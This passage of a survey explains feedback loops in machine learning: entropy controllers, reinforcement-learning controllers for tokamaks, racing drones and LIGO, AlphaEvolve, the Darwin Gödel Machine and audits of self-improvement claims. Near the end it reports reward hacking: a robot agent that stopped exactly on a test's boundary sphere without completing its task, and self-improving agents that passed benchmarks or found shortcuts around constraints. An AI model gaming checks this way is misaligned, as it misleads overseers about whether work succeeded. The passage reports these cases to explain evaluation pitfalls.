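where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. Training then multiplies the weight of successful answers by 1 + α_t and that of failed answers by 1 − α_t, in each case only for tokens to which the model gives a probability above 95%. The target is 0.1, K_p is 1 and K_i is 0.01. If entropy falls to 0.05, the first term is −0.05, so successes count 5% less and failures 5% more, which pushes entropy back up. If the error persists for 100 steps, the sum contributes another −0.05 and doubles the correction.

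The sum matters when something keeps pushing entropy away from the target. Similarly, a heater whose output is proportional to the temperature error leaves a draughty room slightly too cold, because it would give no heat at zero error. When the answers came from an older copy of the model, the first term alone left entropy off target, and adding the sum corrected it. With answers from the current model, the full controller averaged 58.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.2% for ordinary GRPO. But people have to choose the target, and the controller does not measure whether it suits the task.

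Entropy is also an ambiguous measure. It falls when a model abandons wrong approaches, which is good, but also when it loses alternative right ones, which may not be. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two model sizes and found no consistent relation between entropy and accuracy. With one method, entropy fell almost to zero early in training, yet the 7B model still solved 71% of a set of competition problems.

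One of the six methods, Clip-Cov, limits the updates to the few tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* reports that Clip-Cov and a related method improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7B model and 6.4% with a 32B model. But when Yu and colleagues used Clip-Cov to train a 7B model, the model collapsed between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95% to 1%. Nearly every answer failed, so most groups contained no successes for the model to learn from. Clip-Cov only limits updates, so it could not help when most steps produced no useful update.

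## Fusion plasma and racing drones: controllers trained in simulators

The controllers in the previous section act on a training run. Training can also produce a controller, a neural network that steers a machine using its sensor readings. The network needs millions of attempts to learn, and many machines would break during the early ones. Engineers therefore train it in a simulator, which supplies the synthetic data and the states that a program uses to compute the reward.

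### Classical controllers and their limits

The standard industrial controller computes its command from the error e, the gap between the target and the measurement:

command = K_p · e + K_i · (e summed over time) + K_d · (rate of change of e).

Engineers call it a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose a drone is at rest 2 metres below its target height, and a weak battery costs it 0.6 m/s² of upward acceleration. With K_p = 3, K_i = 0.5 and K_d = 2, the controller asks for these accelerations, in m/s²:

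| Moment | Error | Summed error | Climbing speed | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 m | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| One second later | 0.7 m | 1.5 | 1.6 m/s | 2.1 | 0.75 | −3.2 | −0.35 |
| Settled | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

After one second the drone is still too low, but the derivative term is already slowing its climb. Once the drone has settled, the integral term alone makes up for the weak battery. Without that term, the drone would hover 0.2 metres too low, because 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

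A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma (an extremely hot, electrically charged gas) away from its walls. PID loops suit it poorly because each loop links one measured quantity to one command, but a command can affect several quantities, so retuning one loop can upset the others. In the simulations in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026), raising the current in the plasma increased its stored heat but lowered its safety factor, a quantity related to stability. Stretching the plasma vertically raised both.

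A stretched plasma holds heat better, but any vertical displacement grows exponentially unless a controller corrects it. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that 95 of 251 discharges on a Chinese tokamak ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement caused 77% of these disruptions.

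A racing drone is hard to control for different reasons. When its motors are at their limit, it has no thrust left for corrections, and a fast path through one gate can make the next gate impossible to reach. A PID loop reduces the current error without accounting for the gates ahead.

### A tokamak controller for 19 coils

Conventional tokamak control combines precomputed coil currents with separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current, and usually another for its shape. Engineers have to redo much of the controller design for each new shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced this whole system with one neural network on TCV, a Swiss research tokamak with a vessel 1.5 metres high.

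The network runs ten thousand times a second. Each time, it takes in 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of coil currents, as well as the targets for the experiment, and sets the voltages of all 19 coils. No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so the network has to infer it.

The reward scores each objective, such as the current or the position of the plasma's edge, from 0 to 1. It combines the scores in a way that favours improving the worst one. With a geometric mean, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.30. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward to 0.42, whereas raising the 0.9 to 1 increases it only to 0.32. If the plasma breaks a set limit, the simulated run ends with a large penalty.

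The simulator calculates the currents that the voltages produce in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, and finds the plasma shape at which magnetic force balances pressure. It does not model how heat moves through the plasma. Training took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. A larger second network, the critic, learned to predict future rewards and guided the controller's training. The critic could be slow because it never ran on the tokamak, where the controller had only 50 microseconds to compute each command.

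After a conventional controller had started the plasma, the trained network controlled the real tokamak without further adjustment. In a one-second test with changing targets, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, well within the goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. In another test it stabilised a plasma so stretched that an uncorrected displacement would have nearly tripled every 0.7 milliseconds, or seven control steps. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of engineering work. With their own method, they only had to change the starting conditions and the reward.

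Some quantities settled slightly off target. A PID controller removes this error with its integral term, which adds up past errors, but the network had no memory in which to do this. Tracey, Michi and colleagues reduced the error on TCV by changing the network and its training (*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, 2023). Xing and colleagues added an integral term outside the network, which made their controller more robust in simulation. In seven discharges on the real machine, their learned controller typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target height, about as accurately as PID, while driving the coils less hard.

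### Swift's races against human champions

In drone racing, pilots wear video headsets and steer small quadcopters through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 km/h or more. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, a drone that races using only its own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

Swift estimates its position from a camera and a motion sensor, and corrects the estimate when it recognises a gate. The control network receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous command. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates, which a PID controller converts into motor commands.

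At each step the reward is

r = progress + view + smoothness − crash.

The progress term measures how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the next gate, and the view term is higher when the camera points at that gate. The smoothness term penalises abrupt commands. A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt.

The simulator models the propellers, air resistance, battery and PID controller. The network trained on 100 million steps in 50 minutes on a single workstation, with 100 simulated drones flying in parallel.

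The human pilots practised on the track for a week before racing Swift:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second. It reacts in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera has a quarter of the frame rate of theirs. It lost ten races, two because it was slower and eight because it hit a gate or its opponent. Its network received no information about other drones, so it could not take the opponent into account.

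### How errors in the simulator mislead training

Training favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulated drone takes a turn at 20 m/s with a sideways acceleration of 40 m/s². The radius of the turn is 20²/40 = 10 metres. If the real motors can produce only 38 m/s², the radius grows to 10.5 metres and the drone finishes a quarter turn half a metre wide of its intended path, which may be enough to hit a gate. A slower policy would have thrust to spare, but rewarding speed selects policies that use all the thrust the simulator allows. Similarly, training against a checker favours bad outputs that the checker fails to catch.

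*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared two training methods whose policies never crashed in simulation. On the real track, one policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 m/s and the other's by 0.76 m/s, and the policy with the larger difference crashed more often.

Kaufmann and colleagues moved three controllers from a simplified simulator to a more realistic one: a learned policy, a learned policy trained with random variations, and a conventional controller that followed a precalculated path. All three worked in the simplified simulator, where the conventional controller was fastest. None completed a lap once the researchers added either realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate. Conventional methods that optimise against an inaccurate model therefore have the same weakness as learned policies.

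### Fifty seconds of real flight

To correct Swift's simulator, Kaufmann and colleagues recorded three real flights, about 50 seconds in total, while motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's true position. They then compared the recordings with the drone's own estimates and the simulator's predictions.

The errors in the position estimate varied from flight to flight, so the researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible error curves, and gave each simulated flight a different curve. The errors in the predicted acceleration were much more consistent, and the simulator corrected each prediction using the five most similar moments in the recordings.

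After another 20 million training steps in the corrected simulator, the network could complete the track in all the simulated conditions that had defeated the other methods. Those methods got further when given the same data on position errors, but only Swift's network finished reliably. Repeating the procedure with new flights changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one correction was nearly enough.

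The aerodynamic model relied on measured flights, including some on the race track, so the 50 seconds were not the only real data. The corrections are specific to the track and the drone. Swift can fail if the lighting changes, and it never learned to recover from a crash, after which human pilots can often keep flying.

### Varying the simulator and limiting the controller

A few recordings cannot correct for conditions that change from one experiment to the next. Degrave and colleagues therefore varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between simulated runs, within ranges taken from past experiments. The network was not given the chosen values, so it had to learn actions that worked across the whole range. This makes a policy more robust but can also make it more cautious. A drone policy trained for maximum sideways accelerations from 38 to 42 m/s² has to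 choose manoeuvres that are possible at 38, even if the real drone can reach 42.

The range of simulated conditions has to include those the controller will face in use. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested two sets of controllers on DIII-D, an American tokamak. The first set had trained mostly on plasmas without extra heating, and its errors grew as heating raised the pressure. For the second set, the researchers scaled measured temperature and density profiles up or down in each simulated run, and the errors no longer grew with pressure. The height of the X-point, where magnetic field lines cross at the plasma's edge, was still typically off by 4 cm. The researchers attribute this error to the current near the edge, which their training did not control.

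Engineers can also keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator models badly. On TCV, power supplies can get stuck when a coil's current changes direction. Degrave and colleagues penalised currents near zero instead of modelling this fault in detail, and the network learned to change the current's direction quickly. They also ended simulated runs that reached conditions where the simulator was unreliable.

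Limits of this kind shrink the search space. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, the policy controls the plasma's current, heating power and elongation (how stretched it is). Every half second it can change them by at most 0.05 megaamperes, 5 megawatts and 0.01, out of full ranges of 6 megaamperes, 100 megawatts and 0.35. From the middle of these ranges, it can reach only about one ten-thousandth of all combinations in one step. Physics narrows the search further because each combination of settings produces a particular plasma, so the policy never has to consider impossible ones.

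Feedback also compensates for some errors in the simulator, because the controller measures the effect of each action and can correct the next one. Choi and colleagues' policy kept robust control when they replaced the physics model without retraining the policy, though they tested only one trained policy, and only in simulation. But feedback cannot reveal a false reading. If a sensor overstates the plasma's heat, the policy brings the reading to the target and leaves the real plasma too cool, like the room with the faulty thermometer in the first section.

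None of these measures guarantees safety on the real machine. Degrave and colleagues recommend a separate protection system or a simpler backup controller for any tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions.

### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves, ripples in space, by measuring changes of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres in the positions of mirrors. Ground motion is about ten trillion times larger, so controllers have to steady the mirrors. The controllers' sensors work well below about 3 Hz, but between 10 and 30 Hz the readings are almost entirely noise, and a controller that reacts to this noise shakes the mirrors. A weaker controller would add less noise but might not hold the mirrors steady.

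In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to handle this trade-off. Filters separate the simulated signal into frequency bands, and each band gets a score from 0 to 1. One score rewards good alignment at low frequencies, another rewards little control action from 8 to 30 Hz, and a third discourages activity above 40 Hz. The reward is the product of the scores, so the network cannot make up for a failure in one band by doing well in another.

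The researchers fitted the simulator to measurements of the real instrument, then varied the ground motion and the frequency of the mirrors' instability during training. At LIGO's Louisiana observatory, the network reduced control noise between 10 and 30 Hz more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range. It ran for well over an hour in total during tests in 2024.

These tests covered a single control loop, though the researchers describe it as the hardest of its kind to stabilise. Conventional controllers that they optimised by computer reached similar noise levels in simulation, but were too aggressive and unstable to risk on the observatory. The learned controller's advantage was therefore more that it suited the real machine than that it performed well in simulation. In September 2025, GeekWire described the work as a proof of concept that the team hoped to bring into routine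 use.

### Drone races since Swift

In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout contest against human pilots in Abu Dhabi. ESA (2025) calls this the first time an autonomous drone beat human champions in an international competition. Unlike Swift's developers, the Delft team had to use the organisers' drone and track. The drone's network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, without a PID controller in between, according to 科技日报 (2026). But the drone came third in a race among four autonomous drones because it had no way of avoiding collisions, as *MonoRace* (2026) reports.

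Human pilots can still win. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Minchan Kim of South Korea beat another team's autonomous drone in a best-of-nine final in January 2026. The score was tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last race (DroneDJ, 2026).

Races with several drones require a simulator that includes realistic opponents. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues found in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that copies of a policy trained alone had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate in simulated four-drone races. Four policies trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Each policy had adapted to its particular training partners, much as self-play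 can leave a Go program unprepared for an unfamiliar opponent.

Training against a varied pool of earlier and differently trained policies raised this figure to about 90%, with an average lap only 0.03 seconds slower than that of policies trained alone. The resulting policy finished all five real one-on-one races, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. However, the autonomous drones received their own and their opponents' exact positions from motion-capture cameras, whereas Schaepper had only the usual video.

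A network that works directly from camera images also needs a simulator whose images resemble real ones. According to *SkyDreamer* (2025), several earlier systems avoided this problem by giving the network computer-generated images even during real flights. The paper describes a racing drone trained to cope with the difference between simulated and real images.

### Soft contact and long tasks

Geles and colleagues note that learned policies now help robots to clean and cook. Such skills are harder to learn in a simulator than flying, because a small error in simulating contact can change the outcome completely. In open air, a small change in a drone's position usually has a small effect on the forces acting on it. But a robot finger that stops a millimetre short of a glass exerts no force on it, and one that moves a few millimetres too far may knock it over.

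Soft objects add many more unknowns. A few numbers describe a drone's position and motion, but describing a crumpled shirt takes the positions of thousands of points, many of them hidden under folds. Stiffness and friction also differ from one shirt to the next. Engineers have more to measure or to vary in the simulator, and each simulated attempt takes more computation, so the policy gets less practice from the same amount of computing.

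Long tasks also make the reward harder to design. Swift's reward changes as it progresses towards a gate, whereas the quality of a meal may become clear only at the end. Rewards for intermediate steps help, but a policy can learn to collect them without finishing the meal. Small failure rates also build up over many steps unless the robot can notice and repair its mistakes. To learn those repairs, it needs practice in the many situations that mistakes can create, such as a dropped egg or a misplaced pan, and the simulator has to model those accurately too.

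## AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that rewrite programs

The loops in the previous sections improve a neural network by changing its weights. Evolutionary program search usually leaves the weights alone and improves a program instead. A language model proposes edits to the program, and an automatic test scores each new version. Good versions become starting points for further edits, so the improvements accumulate in code that people can read.

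### How evolutionary program search works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. If the goal is to find a large graph with a certain property, the evaluator runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns its size. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one round of the loop:

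1. AlphaEvolve picks a program to improve from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background that the user has provided.
3. A language model replies with an edit, usually a passage of code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program joins the database with its scores.

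Older evolutionary methods changed programs by handwritten rules, which are hard to design well. A language model narrows the search to edits that a programmer might try. Most of these edits can fail without stopping the search, because the evaluator rejects bad ones, often by running a quick test before a slower one. AlphaEvolve combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model that supplied many ideas, with the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro, which supplied fewer but better ones.

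A search that always edited the best program would soon fill its database with minor variants of that program. To preserve variety, AlphaEvolve borrows from two methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and complexity and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even if a long one scores higher. Island models keep several populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs in several ways often helps, even if the user cares about only one score. They suggest that programs scoring well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the language model more varied examples.

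AlphaEvolve tested whether evolution mattered by having the model edit the initial program every time instead of building on earlier results. With the same computing budget, this did worse than the full method on both problems tested.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch (2023), evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a small language model and did not benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve can edit files of several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and works better with stronger models. Because it needs fewer samples, it can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one.

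AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, which works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice, first to blocks and then within them, handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks, so applying it six times over multiplies 4,096×4,096 matrices with (48/49)⁶, or about 88%, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs.

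AlphaEvolve found this method by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Each method corresponds to a way of writing a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, T, as a sum

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R.

Each term stands for one multiplication. The vector u gives the combination of entries to take from the first matrix, v the combination from the second, and w the places in the answer where their product belongs. The aim is to make R as small as possible. The initial program adjusted the vectors gradually to bring the sum closer to T. AlphaEvolve's 15 edits included adding random noise and a penalty for vector entries that were not whole or half numbers. The evaluator rounded the entries to whole or half numbers before checking the sum, so only exact methods could pass.

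AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Some improvements were tiny. For example, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

### Data-centre scheduling and the training of Gemini

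Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve evolved a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processors that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

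The last two terms favour machines on which the job uses similar shares of the free processors and memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3.0, since c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 10 GB free scores −3.5, since m is 0.8. The job therefore goes to the first machine, which still has room for another job of the same size. The second machine would have had 2 processors but only 2 GB left.

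AlphaEvolve tested candidate formulas in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The winning formula also did well on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google adopted it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could understand and debug it.

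AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it uses to write its edits. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which a program called a kernel splits into tiles small enough for the chip to handle. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing tile sizes, using half of the matrix shapes engineers had collected and keeping the other half for testing. The rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

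This closes a loop, since Gemini helped speed up its own training, but each round brings only a small gain. If a kernel that runs 23% faster saves 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. The 1% saving allows about 1% more training, which is unlikely to make the next model much better at finding further savings. AlphaEvolve reduced the work on the kernel from months to days, but a round still cannot finish until Google has trained a new Gemini model.

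### Results since AlphaEvolve's release

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find further mathematical constructions. It also cites work that used the system to establish new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best answer to problems such as the travelling salesman problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied the system to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. AlphaEvolve is now generally available on Google Cloud, according to Google engineer Tamulevičius.

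Other groups have built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The Japanese company Sakana AI reports that its system, ShinkaEvolve, solved complex optimisation problems with only 150 samples. The system also found a training formula that improves mixture-of-experts models, which are large networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

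A user may need much longer to specify a problem than AlphaEvolve needs to search for a solution. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user supplies, but its own search code stays the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that edits its own code. The original Gödel machine would change its code only after proving the change useful, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change.

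The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. The first agent could run commands and edit files, though only by overwriting a whole file at a time. In each of 80 rounds, the DGM picked a parent from its archive of agents. The parent examined its own test results, proposed a new feature, and added it to a copy of its code. The resulting child attempted 10 coding tasks, and more if it did well. The archive kept every child that could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The language model's weights never changed.

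An agent with a score of α and n working children had a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those with few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 24% |
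| 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 11% |

The DGM is most likely to pick the agent in the middle row, which scores fairly well and has no children yet. Even the weakest agent can be picked, in case it contains an idea that becomes useful later. The best agent on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

On SWE-bench, the score rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have a language model choose the best attempt.

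Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method switched off:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent edits the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit made later improvement harder, and the agents hardly improved. The third row shows the result of keeping the improver, the part of a system that proposes changes to it, fixed. With the first agent as the improver throughout, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM, so most of the gain did not require self-improvement. On Polyglot, the version with the fixed improver solved 5 fewer tasks out of 50 than the full DGM.

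The gain was smaller on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably because the search had selected agents that suited the 50 tasks it used. Some of the improvement did carry over to other tasks and models. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the first agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the first agent with the same model. The best agent from the Polyglot search did not transfer as well. It beat the first agent by only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, and by about one point on Polyglot when the agents used either of two Claude models instead of OpenAI's o3-mini.

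One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no malicious behaviour. But Sakana AI, which helped develop the DGM, says that in two years of building self-improving systems it has seen edits that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

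### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes several later systems. One of them, HGM, guides its search by the performance of an agent's descendants, because an agent's own score can be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be.

The Mendel Gödel Machine raised accuracy from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in its search. On two other software benchmarks, the same agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points. A comparison agent evolved with HGM lost 3.4 points on one of them.

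The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its judges along with its agents and checks each new judge against a fixed reference. However, the panels that score the final agents include one of the system's own judges. Without that judge, the system's proof-writing agent scored 4.03, about the same as a human-designed agent (4.08).

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The DGM and its successors rely on benchmarks to score their edits. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six language models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, without such an outside test. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations of its own design, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished.

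In 18 of the 54 runs, Stroganov told the models to create a better version of themselves. Only 7 of these runs (39%) converged, meaning the model declared itself finished. Six of the seven were by Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always stopped within two rounds. In one run, GPT-4o was still making changes after 101 rounds.

A model can declare itself finished without having improved, so Stroganov checked a sample of the changes. The same model answered a question under the old prompt and the new one, then judged the answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers switched places:

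| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first prompt they wrote, but across all five models, the first prompt beat no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons. GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 and made its answers worse more often than better. The judge preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that earlier prompts produced, but GPT-5.1 did not detect the decline during its runs.

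The Claude models ran 14 to 18 test conversations per round and rejected about 70% of their drafts, whereas GPT-4o ran fewer than three and rejected 4%. Grok-4 once added only the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward". Because the models judged their own answers, the verdicts may reflect their preferences. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Does the improver get better?

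A system can keep improving even if its improver does not, and its gains can shrink even if the improver is getting better, because the easy improvements run out. In ECG-RSI, a loop for training models to read electrocardiograms, three rounds brought average gains of 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on outside benchmarks. Those figures alone cannot show whether the improver got better or worse.

The difficulty is that the system and the improver change together. Let G(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. An ordinary run measures only two of the four combinations in this made-up example:

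| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | +10 points | not measured |
| Later system | not measured | +4 points |

A swap test measures the missing combination in the top row by applying the later improver to the earlier system. If the gain is 15 points, the later improver is better, at least for that system, even though gains fell during the run. If it is 10, the improver is as effective as before, and the later system was harder to improve. Both improvers need the same budget, because otherwise the later one might produce a larger gain just by trying more candidates. The final comparison should also use tasks that the loop never used to choose between versions.

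The DGM's comparison with a fixed improver shows that a whole run went better when the improver could change. But the two runs worked on different agents along the way, so this was not a swap test, in which the first and last agents would each edit copies of the same agent.

The few swap tests so far have produced mixed results. In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built MetaRSI, which edits a model's training data, its weights and the code around it, and revises how it proposes those edits. They improved one copy of a system with the original improver and another with the revised one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2.

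STOP, an earlier program that rewrites its own improver, produced a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE² compared an improver it had discovered with one that people had designed. Over three runs each, the discovered improver reached 0.780 and the human-designed one reached 0.782, and AIDE²'s developers called the result inconclusive.

Showing that improvement is accelerating would take repeated swap tests in which the later improver's advantage kept growing. The MetaRSI result also comes from code and science questions whose answers a program can check. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of the 45 self-improving systems they surveyed depend on such checks.

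### The October 2026 audit

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement and examined the evidence in 114 studies of working loops, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement. Among those 90, they found:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in choosing versions | 54 of 90 (60%) |
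| Gains build up over rounds | Independent tests at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
| The loop works repeatedly | Two or more full reruns with independent tests | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver gets better | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, often between a changing improver and a fixed one. A missing test does not show that a claim is false. The true shares may be lower than the table suggests, because an AI assistant did much of the classification and a human reader was stricter. In a random sample that people checked, 45% of the studies that call themselves recursive self-improvement tested the final system on unused tasks, and 14% tested two or more reruns.

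Independent tests matter because a loop can appear to improve by luck. Suppose it tries N edits that make no difference and accepts one whenever its score beats the best so far. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the expected number of accepted edits is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is 4.2 for 99 edits. The best score will exceed the first by an average of 2.5 standard deviations. If every version really solves 30% of tasks and each test uses 50 fresh tasks, the standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, so the loop will report a gain of about 16 points without having improved anything. Using the same tasks each time usually reduces the effect, because the errors are then similar from one test to the next. For the DGM, with 80 new agents and a starting score of 14%, the same calculation gives about 12 points on Polyglot. The actual gain on the 50 tasks was 24 points,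 so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

New tasks do not help if the test misses certain failures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics study in which the loop accepted only changes that passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. Changes repeatedly passed, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds. One test used a spherical boundary to decide whether the robot had reached its goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. People had to make about two repairs to the software around the agent for every skill change the loop accepted.

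## Training language models on text written by language models

Developers now train language models on trillions of tokens of text that other models wrote. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine could run each new program and measure how well it worked, but there is no such test for a page about the history of chemistry. Most of this text also lacks the check for right answers that R1-Zero relied on. It usually stays useful because the model writing it has to work from a human document.

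### Why developers generate training text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that by 2028 the largest models will train on all publicly available human text. Good text runs short sooner than that. The models in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of about 27 trillion unique tokens, and the developers found that their first mixture repeated its most valuable parts too often.

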